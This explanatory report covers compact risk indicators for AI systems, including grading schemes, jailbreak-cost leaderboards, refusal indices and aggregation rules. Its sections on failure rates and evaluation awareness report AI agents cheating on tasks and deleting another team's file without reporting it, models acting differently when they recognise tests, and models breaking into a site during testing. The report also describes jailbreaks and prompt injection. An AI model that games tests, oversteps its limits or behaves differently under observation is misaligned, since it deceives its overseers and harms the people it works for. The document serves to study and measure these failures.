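# Standardised compact risk indicators for AI systems

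## What a compact risk indicator is and who reads it

A compact risk indicator is a small, fixed-format summary of the risk that an AI system poses, such as a letter grade, a coloured light, a short code or a row of numbers. The issuer derives it from the evidence by a stated rule, so that readers can compare systems. A developer's statement that "we consider this model safe" is short, but it doesn't allow this comparison because it gives no rule that others could apply to a rival model.

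Most published evidence about AI safety is in longer documents. A model card describes one trained model, including its purpose, its test results and the uses to avoid. A system card covers the model together with the filters, interface and other software around it. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta formalised this idea, arguing that risk comes from the interaction of data, model and product and that a card for the model alone is not enough. In a safety framework, a developer commits in advance to particular safety measures if its systems reach particular thresholds. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

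In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) intended the cards to be one to two pages long. Cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, are still that short, with a median of 451 words for the most downloaded models (*Learning From the Best*, 2026). Short cards often leave out awkward details. Of the 100 cards studied for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, but only about 60 per cent mentioned uses outside its intended scope.

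The leading developers publish long documents instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an evidence sheet behind that organisation's safety grades for AI companies, lists the card for Anthropic's Claude 4 at 122 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 210 pages long. Readers can miss bad results in documents of that length. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that the company's June 2026 card reported safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In one of these, a test found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. In a fixed format, a worse result has to appear in the same place as the better one before it.

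Long documents can contain compact verdicts. In the September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic harm from alignment risks (roughly, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". These are levels on an ordered scale, so a one-word change is enough to show readers that the assessed risk has risen. But Anthropic chose the level by judgement, citing its greater uncertainty after recent incidents. An outsider could not repeat that judgement on a competitor's model, so the rating is only partly an indicator in the sense used here.

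### Hazard, risk and the other basic terms

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, a definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies to AI. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A chatbot that can write working malware is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how likely somebody is to use the chatbot in an attack and how much damage the attack would do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. On a label, this confusion can mislead readers, because someone who tests what a model can do and then prints "risk: high" has implied a probability that nobody estimated.

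*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two standard definitions of risk. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Of the two, the Guide 51 definition fits a risk indicator.

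A capability is something a system can do and how well it does it under given conditions. An evaluation is a set of tests that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harmful use or behaviour, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A very capable model with strong safeguards may pose less risk than a moderately capable one with none.

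### From test results to a printed grade

Every compact indicator has the same working parts, whether or not its makers spell them out:

1. Measurement: the tests, and what counts as a failure.
2. Aggregation: the rule that combines many test results into one score.
3. Cut-offs: the values at which a score passes from one level to the next.
4. Coding: the letter, colour, code or number that stands for the result.
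5. Uncertainty mark: a sign of how far off the result could be.
6. Date of validity: the version that the rating covers and the day it lapses.

An evaluator tests an invented chatbot, Tern 2, with 400 harmful requests, 100 each on cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and self-harm. The evaluator puts each request to Tern in five versions, one plain and four with jailbreaks, and 52 of these 2,000 attempts get a harmful answer. The evaluator then aggregates the results with a worst-case score, which takes the worst result for each test item, so a request counts as a failure if any of its five versions gets a harmful answer. Tern fails on 5 cyberattack requests, 4 on biological weapons, 22 on fraud and 9 on self-harm, a total of 40 out of 400, or 10 per cent. The grades are A for below 2 per cent, B for 2 to below 8, C for 8 to below 20, and D for 20 or above, so Tern gets a C. Because the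 400 requests are only a sample, the usual margin of error puts the true rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, which includes part of the B band. The evaluator adds this range of grades, the version and an expiry date, and the final label is "C (B–C), version 2.1, valid to 30 June 2027 or next update".

The letter depends a good deal on the scoring rule, even when the chatbot and the tests stay the same. If the evaluator had averaged over all attempts, the result would have been 52 out of 2,000, or 2.6 per cent, and Tern would have received a B. If the rule had used the worst of the four topics, Tern would have received a D because of its 22 per cent on fraud.

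The coding step leaves a choice of forms. The table shows the main ones, all invented for Tern.

| Form | Example | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter grade | C | Rank Tern against other chatbots, given the same tests |
| Traffic light | Amber | See at once that some caution is in order |
| Severity code | H2-E3: Medium | Read harm (2 of 4) and ease of attack (3 of 4) separately, then the level |
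| Row of percentages | Cyber 5, biology 4, fraud 22, self-harm 9 | Find the weak spot |
| Natural units | About 3 hours for a practised attacker to get past the filters | Judge the result without a key |

Several of these forms are already in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' frameworks in percentages, and one developer's framework gets 10 per cent for how far it quantifies the risk it will tolerate. The same framework uses natural units elsewhere, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Natural units are attractive because readers can understand them without a table of cut-offs, but somebody has to estimate the quantities, and for rare disasters there is little evidence to work from.

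### Operators, regulators and buyers

An operator is the person or organisation that runs or supervises an AI system in use. If a bank has put Tern on its customer service line and a supervisor sees it giving odd answers about transfers, she has seconds, perhaps minutes, to decide whether to stop it, restrict it or leave it alone. She needs to know what has changed and what to do about it. Tern's C doesn't help, because Tern also had a C yesterday. A coloured light can help if each colour comes with an instruction and the light follows the live system.

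Regulators work over months, so speed hardly matters to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives two uses for a risk assessment: ranking risks by priority and finding out whether any of them crosses a threshold that requires action. For both, a regulator needs different companies to run the same tests under the same rule, and must be able to trace the grade back to the evidence when a company disputes it. Consistency between jurisdictions matters more than speed. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that without shared technical standards one jurisdiction may class a system as low risk while another classes it as high risk, so that developers pay for duplicate assessments.

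Another reader is the buyer, such as a hospital choosing a chatbot for its appointments desk, who chooses once and lives with the choice. An overall grade helps the hospital cut a list of ten products to three, but it then needs to know how risky each one is for its own use and how long that assessment will hold. Sherman and Eisenberg wrote *AI Risk Profiles* (2023) for corporate procurement and for regulators who know something about AI. They argue that risk is the right common language because managers without technical training already weigh it in their decisions. That may be true, but people who share a language can still have different questions. Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for a model card, from developers to people affected by a model's decisions.

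Food labels are an example of a single panel that has to serve everybody. *Can We Trust AI Agents in the Supermarket?* (2026) describes how some shoppers check the label for an allergen that could kill them, while others want a quick idea of the sugar content. Both groups have to read the same small print. EU rules let manufacturers use lower-case letters as small as 1.2 millimetres high, or 0.9 on small packages, and manufacturers often put the text on a curve or near a fold.

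### Why a refrigerator is easier

A refrigerator has one function. A laboratory can measure how much electricity one unit uses, and others from the same production line will use about the same amount in a kitchen.

People use AI models for many purposes, including ones the developer never planned. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting and the tools connected to them, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their system. It is also hard to define what is being rated. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos to vetted customers, with looser ones. Because the safeguards differ, a single grade for both would be wrong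 for one of them.

Models also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026, and the company added a changelog with corrections within two days. Version 5.1 followed on 1 September. A label printed in June would have been two versions behind by 9 November, the date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

AI systems, unlike refrigerators, also face deliberate attacks. A test of safeguards measures how well a model withstood the attacks that testers knew about at the time, so a new jailbreak can make the rating wrong even if the model hasn't changed. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

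### From food labels to risk profiles

Compact labels are much older than AI. Nutrition panels put a food's contents into a standard table. The European Union's energy label, which dates from the 1990s, went further by sorting appliances into lettered classes. Both labels were based on quantities that laboratories knew how to measure.

Mitchell and colleagues, who presented the model card at a conference in January 2019, drew on this tradition. They cited the datasheets that come with electronic components, and based the section on out-of-scope uses on warning labels for food and toys. Their main concern was that a good overall figure can hide poor results for particular groups. Commercial face recognition systems, for example, had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and nobody had noticed until the systems were in use. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked developers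 to break results down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex. Their argument also counts against reducing a model card to a single grade.

By 2023 people were using chatbots for many kinds of work, and Sherman and Eisenberg, of the company Credo AI, judged that model cards no longer suited such systems. They wrote that the cards set no standard for disclosing risk, and that a list of intended uses is little help when the concern is unintended ones. Their risk profile has nine headings: abuse and misuse, compliance, environmental and societal impact, explainability and transparency, fairness and bias, long-term and existential risk, performance and robustness, privacy, and security. They used public information to fill in profiles for five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot. Each profile is several pages long and has a summary table showing which of the nine risks apply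 and whether the developer has done anything about them.

Sherman and Eisenberg acknowledged that a table of yes-or-no marks, or a count of them, gives every risk the same weight. A remote possibility, such as a language model learning to acquire resources for itself, can then look as pressing as the same model bringing racial stereotypes into hiring decisions today. Scores would fix this only if someone could supply the weights, and without data on actual harms, those weights would be the profiler's own opinions. Sherman and Eisenberg kept the yes-or-no marks as the more conservative choice.

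Since then, researchers have tested such labels on readers, and some of the design work has shifted towards labels that machines can read. Wasi and colleagues want an AI "nutrition label" to be a structured file, with a version number, that software can check and compare. They base the idea on the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components that became a de facto requirement in the United States through an executive order and government purchasing rules. There is plenty of test data to draw on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that puts reported test results into a common format, held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 4 June 2026, though these lean towards English-language tests and the largest models. There is less agreement on what the label should include. The minimum set that Wasi and colleagues propose covers bias, energy use and the origin of the training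 data. Even if a developer filled in all of it accurately, a buyer would still not know how often the model helps someone who asks it for a weapon.

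## What the indicators measure

A "safety" rating may report any of several things, including how often a model helps someone who asks it for a weapon, how much the model could do without restrictions, how much work it takes to get past its safeguards, and what its developer does about safety. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a reader learns little from a grade labelled only "safety".

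### Capability, behaviour, safeguards and practices

To rate harmful capability, testers give a model tasks that an attacker would need done, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. They want to measure the most the model can do, so they sometimes test a variant with reduced safety training that seldom refuses. They often report the result as a threshold level. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic places the model at CB-1, which covers making known chemical or biological weapons, but not at CB-2, which covers new ones. The level would be the same if Anthropic removed every filter from the product, so it can't show how likely a customer is to get help making such weapons.

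Testers rate behaviour by giving the model ordinary jobs or plainly harmful requests and counting how often it does something wrong. They report the result as a percentage of requests or of runs, where a run is one attempt at one job. The percentage holds for the situations the testers thought of and the set-up they used. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, meaning a model that carries out multi-step work with tools, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Customers presumably see fewer failures with those safeguards in place, but the test can't show how many fewer.

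To measure safeguards, testers attack the system and record the percentage of attempts that succeed, the hours a success takes or the money it costs. Tern 2's 10 per cent mostly measured safeguards, because four of the five versions of each request used a jailbreak. Such a score doesn't account for new jailbreaks or for what a successful attacker gains, which is very little if the model provides no more information than a public library.

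A rating of practices applies to a company. Reviewers read its policies, test reports and public statements, then give it a letter grade or a point score. All the company's models share that rating, however differently they behave.

### Grading the company

The best-known rating of practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence on each company and graded each domain from A to F, using weights they chose themselves. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can check the evidence but can't recompute the result.

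The scale is the American grade point system, in which A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for F. "Existential safety" in the table mainly covers a company's plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.

| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
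| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
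| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scores fit a rule that gives each company the highest grade whose minimum score it has reached. Anthropic, at 2.66, is just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. OpenAI has dropped from a C+ to a C since the winter edition and is 0.02 short of a C+. If scores were rounded to the nearest grade, both companies would be one step higher, and xAI would have a D- instead of an F.

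Some of the indicators are only distantly related to the risk of any particular model. The information-sharing domain counts whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Other indicators do concern models, such as the four standard safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) among the nine indicators in the current-harms domain. The overall grade therefore combines company practices with some model behaviour.

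One of the institute's indicators covers serious incidents and how companies respond to them. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C can't reflect an incident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) gives this incident as an example of dangerous behaviour emerging before release.

### Failure rates

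The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, rates models instead of companies. It launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas and separate reports on 78 models. Each benchmark has its own failure rate. For chemical and biological misuse, the rate measures safeguards, as the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For cheating (known as reward hacking), it measures behaviour, as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

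| Model | Chemical misuse, per attempt | Biological misuse, per attempt | Cheating, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

A small chance of success per attempt can become a large one for an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, 50 tries at 1.4 per cent each would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51 per cent. At 5.7 per cent each, the probability would be about 95 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one attack will often resist near copies of it, which lowers the probability, while attackers learn from earlier attempts, which raises it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports Gray Swan's finding that safeguards against chemical and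 biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

The cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The seven models that cheated least are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5), so the order of the models that cheated least means little. The gap between the models that cheated least and most is far too large to be due to chance.

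A buyer can't treat the cheating score as a measure of general safety. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to the developers it rates.

### The price of an attack

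*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI on 29 July 2026, rates the strength of a model's safeguards by the estimated cost, in dollars, of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI uses this term for a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. To search for such attacks, it built a toolkit of known attacks and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions.

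An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58, and one for the cyber domain alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Dollars have an advantage over percentages here because readers can compare them with an attacker's likely budget. Almost anyone can afford $58. That figure is a measured cost, whereas $14,000 is the point up to which FAR.AI's search found nothing. The $14,000 figure therefore can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better defended, or whether either would fall at $15,000 or at $1 million.

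FAR.AI also notes that its figures assume a low-effort attacker who has its toolkit, and that for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and describes the leaderboard as a floor that doesn't certify any model as secure.

### Refusing the right requests

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on most tests of misuse but would be useless. The Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tries to account for this. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

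Suppose an indicator gives 60 per cent of the weight to refusing harmful requests and 40 per cent to answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89. A model that refuses 87 per cent and answers 92 per cent also scores 89, but it helps with 13 per cent of harmful requests instead of 5 per cent. A regulator worried about weapons would therefore want the two rates reported separately.

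The index draws on five evaluations. Four are adapted from public ones, and Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to test whether refusals hold up under common jailbreaks. One of the public sets, *FORTRESS* (2025), has 500 harmful prompts written by experts, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Each harmful prompt also comes with four to seven questions that a grader uses to decide whether the reply was dangerous. Another, OR-Bench, tests whether models refuse too much. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a version in which a program looks for typical refusal phrases and counts any other reply as an answer, so a vague and useless reply would pass.

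Artificial Analysis started with harms that almost everyone condemns, including cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. The first version tests how models answer requests and leaves malicious use of tools for later. It therefore doesn't measure the behaviour in the recent incidents that open Artificial Analysis's article, in which models pursued a goal persistently and did damage on the way.

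Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, but it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety filters. That is realistic, because an attacker can do the same. But if a hospital installs an open-weight model behind a good filter, the score understates the safety of its system.

### One developer across several ratings

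xAI, the maker of Grok, appears in several of these ratings.

| Rating | What it covers | Date | Result for xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | The company's practices | Evidence to 3 June 2026 | F (0.65) |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Safeguards of Grok 4.5 | 29 July 2026 | $58 |
| Gray Swan | Cheating by Grok 4.7 | December 2026 | 50.9% |

All three results are poor, but they only partly support one another. The reviewers stopped collecting evidence before FAR.AI published, and the two tests covered different versions of Grok and different kinds of failure. The results don't show whether xAI's safeguards got better or worse between July and December.

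The Systemic Risk Index, which has its own scoring rule, gives xAI a C+, six steps above the F it gets from the Future of Life Institute. Different weights can't explain the gap, because xAI's best grade in any of the institute's six domains is a D. Timing could explain a little, as xAI fell from D to F between the institute's winter and summer editions. Most of the difference must come from counting other things or from judging the same things more leniently. xAI's published safety framework is a likely source of the difference. An index that gave credit for having a framework could be fairly generous, but the institute's reviewers looked at what the framework commits xAI to, and the institute concluded that no procedure connects a breach of its thresholds to decisions about deployment.

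Google's results vary more than xAI's. Google's AI division has a C for practices, but in Gray Swan's cheating test one Gemini model scored 8.0 per cent and another scored 62.8 per cent. The company's grade would not help a buyer choose between those two models.

### Why a result may not carry over to use

Tests cover only a small part of what people do with a model. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compares results from standard benchmarks with results under attack. On the standard benchmarks, GPT-5.2 gave safe replies 91.59 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 88.06 per cent, according to the report's project page. Under adversarial testing, worst-case safety rates fell below 6 per cent. The benchmark rates are closer to what happens when people make harmful requests directly, while the worst-case rates are closer to what a determined attacker could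 achieve.

The choice of benchmark version can hide this gap. HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, originally came with 16 attack methods. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard gives each model the requests directly, without those attacks. HELM Safety is one of the benchmarks behind the Future of Life Institute's grades. The lab also marks HarmBench as saturated, meaning models now score so well that it hardly distinguishes between them.

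Two tests of the same behaviour can disagree. Gray Swan found that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheat at a rate of 4.1 per cent. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 30 per cent for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs. The two groups built different test environments, and an operator's own system will differ from both. Lack of time also limits what tests can cover. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks.

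Test items can also end up in training data. Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include published test questions. A model may then do well on those questions but no better on new ones. A developer could also train on them deliberately to improve its rating. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. *FORTRESS* splits its items into a public set and a private one. Artificial Analysis relies largely on public evaluations, which lets outsiders inspect the questions but leaves its index more exposed to this problem.

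A harder problem is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which Anthropic acknowledged repeatedly in 2026. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of this recognition "significant, and not always verbalized", so a tester who reads only what the model writes will miss some cases. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

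Anthropic has since measured how often its models treat a situation as a test and act differently as a result. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity goes through transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the share of transcripts that reached this threshold as 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Without that information, readers know that the test results are doubtful but not how to correct them.

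peralice made a first attempt at measuring the effect, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. With the usual instructions, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. This is one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it held more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised every time could understate its cheating in real use about fivefold. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent, so an evaluator couldn't work out a correction on one version and apply it to the next.

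## Combining many results into one score

To turn dozens of test results into one score, an evaluator has to put them on a common scale (normalisation), decide how much each one counts (weighting) and choose a rule for combining them (aggregation). Any of these choices can change which system scores better, even if every test result is accurate.

### Scales and weights

Test results come in percentages, hours and dollars, and a high number can be bad, as with a cheating rate, or good, as with the cost of a jailbreak. Evaluators usually reverse some of the scales so that higher always means safer. They then pick a worst and a best value for each test and place the result between them on a scale from 0 to 100.

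Suppose an evaluator converts jailbreak costs like those FAR.AI published into points out of 100, on a linear scale from $0 to $14,000. A model that costs $58 to jailbreak gets 0.4 points and one that costs $300 gets 2, so they look almost equally bad. On a logarithmic scale from $1 to $14,000, where every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, the same costs give 43 and 60 points.

Points on a shared scale aren't automatically worth the same. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of a legal score and a quantitative score that both run from 0 to 1. A gain of 0.05 may not represent the same improvement in both. Likewise, five points on fraud and five points on biological weapons represent very different amounts of harm, but a plain average counts them equally.

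Many indices weight all their tests equally. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, averages six tests of high-risk behaviour in its Risk Index, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Equal weights can still favour one kind of behaviour. If three of the six tests measured nearly the same thing, that thing would make up half the score.

Safety benchmarks often overlap in what they measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for underlying traits that explain the results. One trait explained 47 per cent of the variation between models, and three explained 77 per cent: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that did well on HarmBench nearly always did well on SORRY-Bench, another refusal benchmark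 (correlation 0.89), so an average that includes both largely counts the same behaviour twice. Models that did well on either tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests. Refusing more of everything therefore raises a model's average, because the model gains on several tests and loses on one.

### Mean, geometric mean and minimum

An invented chatbot, Plover 4, scores 90 on cyberattacks, 85 on fraud, 80 on self-harm and 25 on biological weapons. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number: (90 + 85 + 80 + 25) / 4 = 70. The geometric mean is the fourth root of their product: (90 × 85 × 80 × 25)^(1/4), or about 62.5. The minimum is the lowest score, 25.

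The table shows what happens to each result if Plover's developer gains ten points in the weakest or the strongest category.

| Rule | Plover 4 now | Biological weapons up from 25 to 35 | Cyberattacks up from 90 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Geometric mean | 62.5 | 68.0 | 64.2 |
| Minimum | 25 | 35 | 25 |

The arithmetic mean measures how well Plover does across the categories overall. A surplus in one category makes up for an equal shortfall in another, a property that *Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls perfect substitutability. The geometric mean also measures overall performance, but it penalises an uneven record. The minimum shows how bad Plover's weakest category is.

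All three belong to one family, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes with an exponent p. The evaluator raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. The result is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. At p = −1, the harmonic mean, Plover scores about 53. The choice of rule determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses.

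The stricter rules have practical drawbacks. The minimum is a poor guide to progress because it stays the same when a developer improves anything except the weakest category. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which measures how efficiently organisations use AI, avoids this by replacing zeros with one billionth on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of floor greatly affects the score of a system that reaches it. If Plover scored zero on biological weapons, a floor of one billionth would give it an overall score of about 0.5 out of 100, while a floor of one hundredth would give it 28.

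### When a strong result may offset a weak one

Offsetting is reasonable when the scores are repeated measurements of the same thing, such as two sets of fraud requests, or when the harms are similar in size and the reader would accept a little more of one for a little less of the other. It makes little sense for Plover, because refusing to write phishing emails does not reduce the harm from a biological attack.

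*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that no choice of positive weights prevents a system from averaging higher than another while doing worse in a critical category. With four equal weights, a chatbot that scores 100, 100, 100 and 0 averages 75, so it ranks above a chatbot that scores 70 in every category, even if the zero is for biological weapons. The paper concludes that an average may be used to rank systems that already meet the essential requirements, but shouldn't be used to decide whether they meet them.

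This suggests a two-stage rule. The evaluator first sets a minimum score for each critical category, then averages scores only for systems that meet every minimum. If the minimum for biological weapons is 50, Plover fails, and its mean of 70 does not appear on a label. Choosing the minimum is the hard part, since a system at 49 fails and one at 51 passes.

Offsetting also gives a developer an easy way to improve its rank. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows that the strategy requiring the least effort under an arithmetic mean is to train for the tests with the largest possible gains until the total gain is large enough. A developer three points behind in each of four categories needs 12 points in total to catch up, and can gain them all in the easiest category.

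### The Systemic Risk Index

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built the Systemic Risk Index from 19 public benchmarks and used it to rate 18 models. The index gives xAI a C+. They took four risk categories from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They matched benchmarks to these categories and thinned out similar items, which left 1,188.

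Each model first answers every item as published, but these answers don't count towards the score because the model may have memorised public test questions. The model then gets the item in four altered forms: a paraphrase, a switch between formal and casual language, a change of framing (for example, to "how would one do this?"), and a request to reconsider its first answer. Finally, the item appears inside a simulated deployment, with a job description for the model, invented documents and some pressure to finish the task. Hermes 4 70B, another AI model, writes the paraphrases, the changes of tone and the simulations.

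The average score gives half the weight to the altered forms and half to the simulations. The worst-case score, like Tern 2's, takes only the lowest result for each item and averages these over the items, so a model can do very badly on some items without its score reaching zero.

All 18 models scored lower under the worst-case rule, by 14 to 37 points.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
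| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | 14.76 |
| Grok 4.5 | 77.41 | 59.29 | 18.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.81 | 16.22 | 28.59 |

Part of the fall is arithmetic, since the lowest of several results can't be above their average. If a model independently failed each of five versions of an item 10 per cent of the time, it would fail at least one version of 41 per cent of the items. Worst-case scores from two indices are therefore comparable only if both use the same number of versions per item.

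Ranking the models by their worst case instead of their average changed the order little. Three pairs of neighbours swapped places, and Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, fell from 11th to 13th. The gaps between models changed more. Llama and Gemma were 0.07 points apart on average, but Llama was more than 14 points worse in the worst case, so its failures must be spread over many more items. Gemma is therefore the better choice for an operator who expects users to rephrase refused requests, a difference the averages do not show.

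The models' scores differed much more in the simulations than on the reworded items. Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81 on the original items and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80. In the simulated deployments, Qwen fell to 64 and GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 88.

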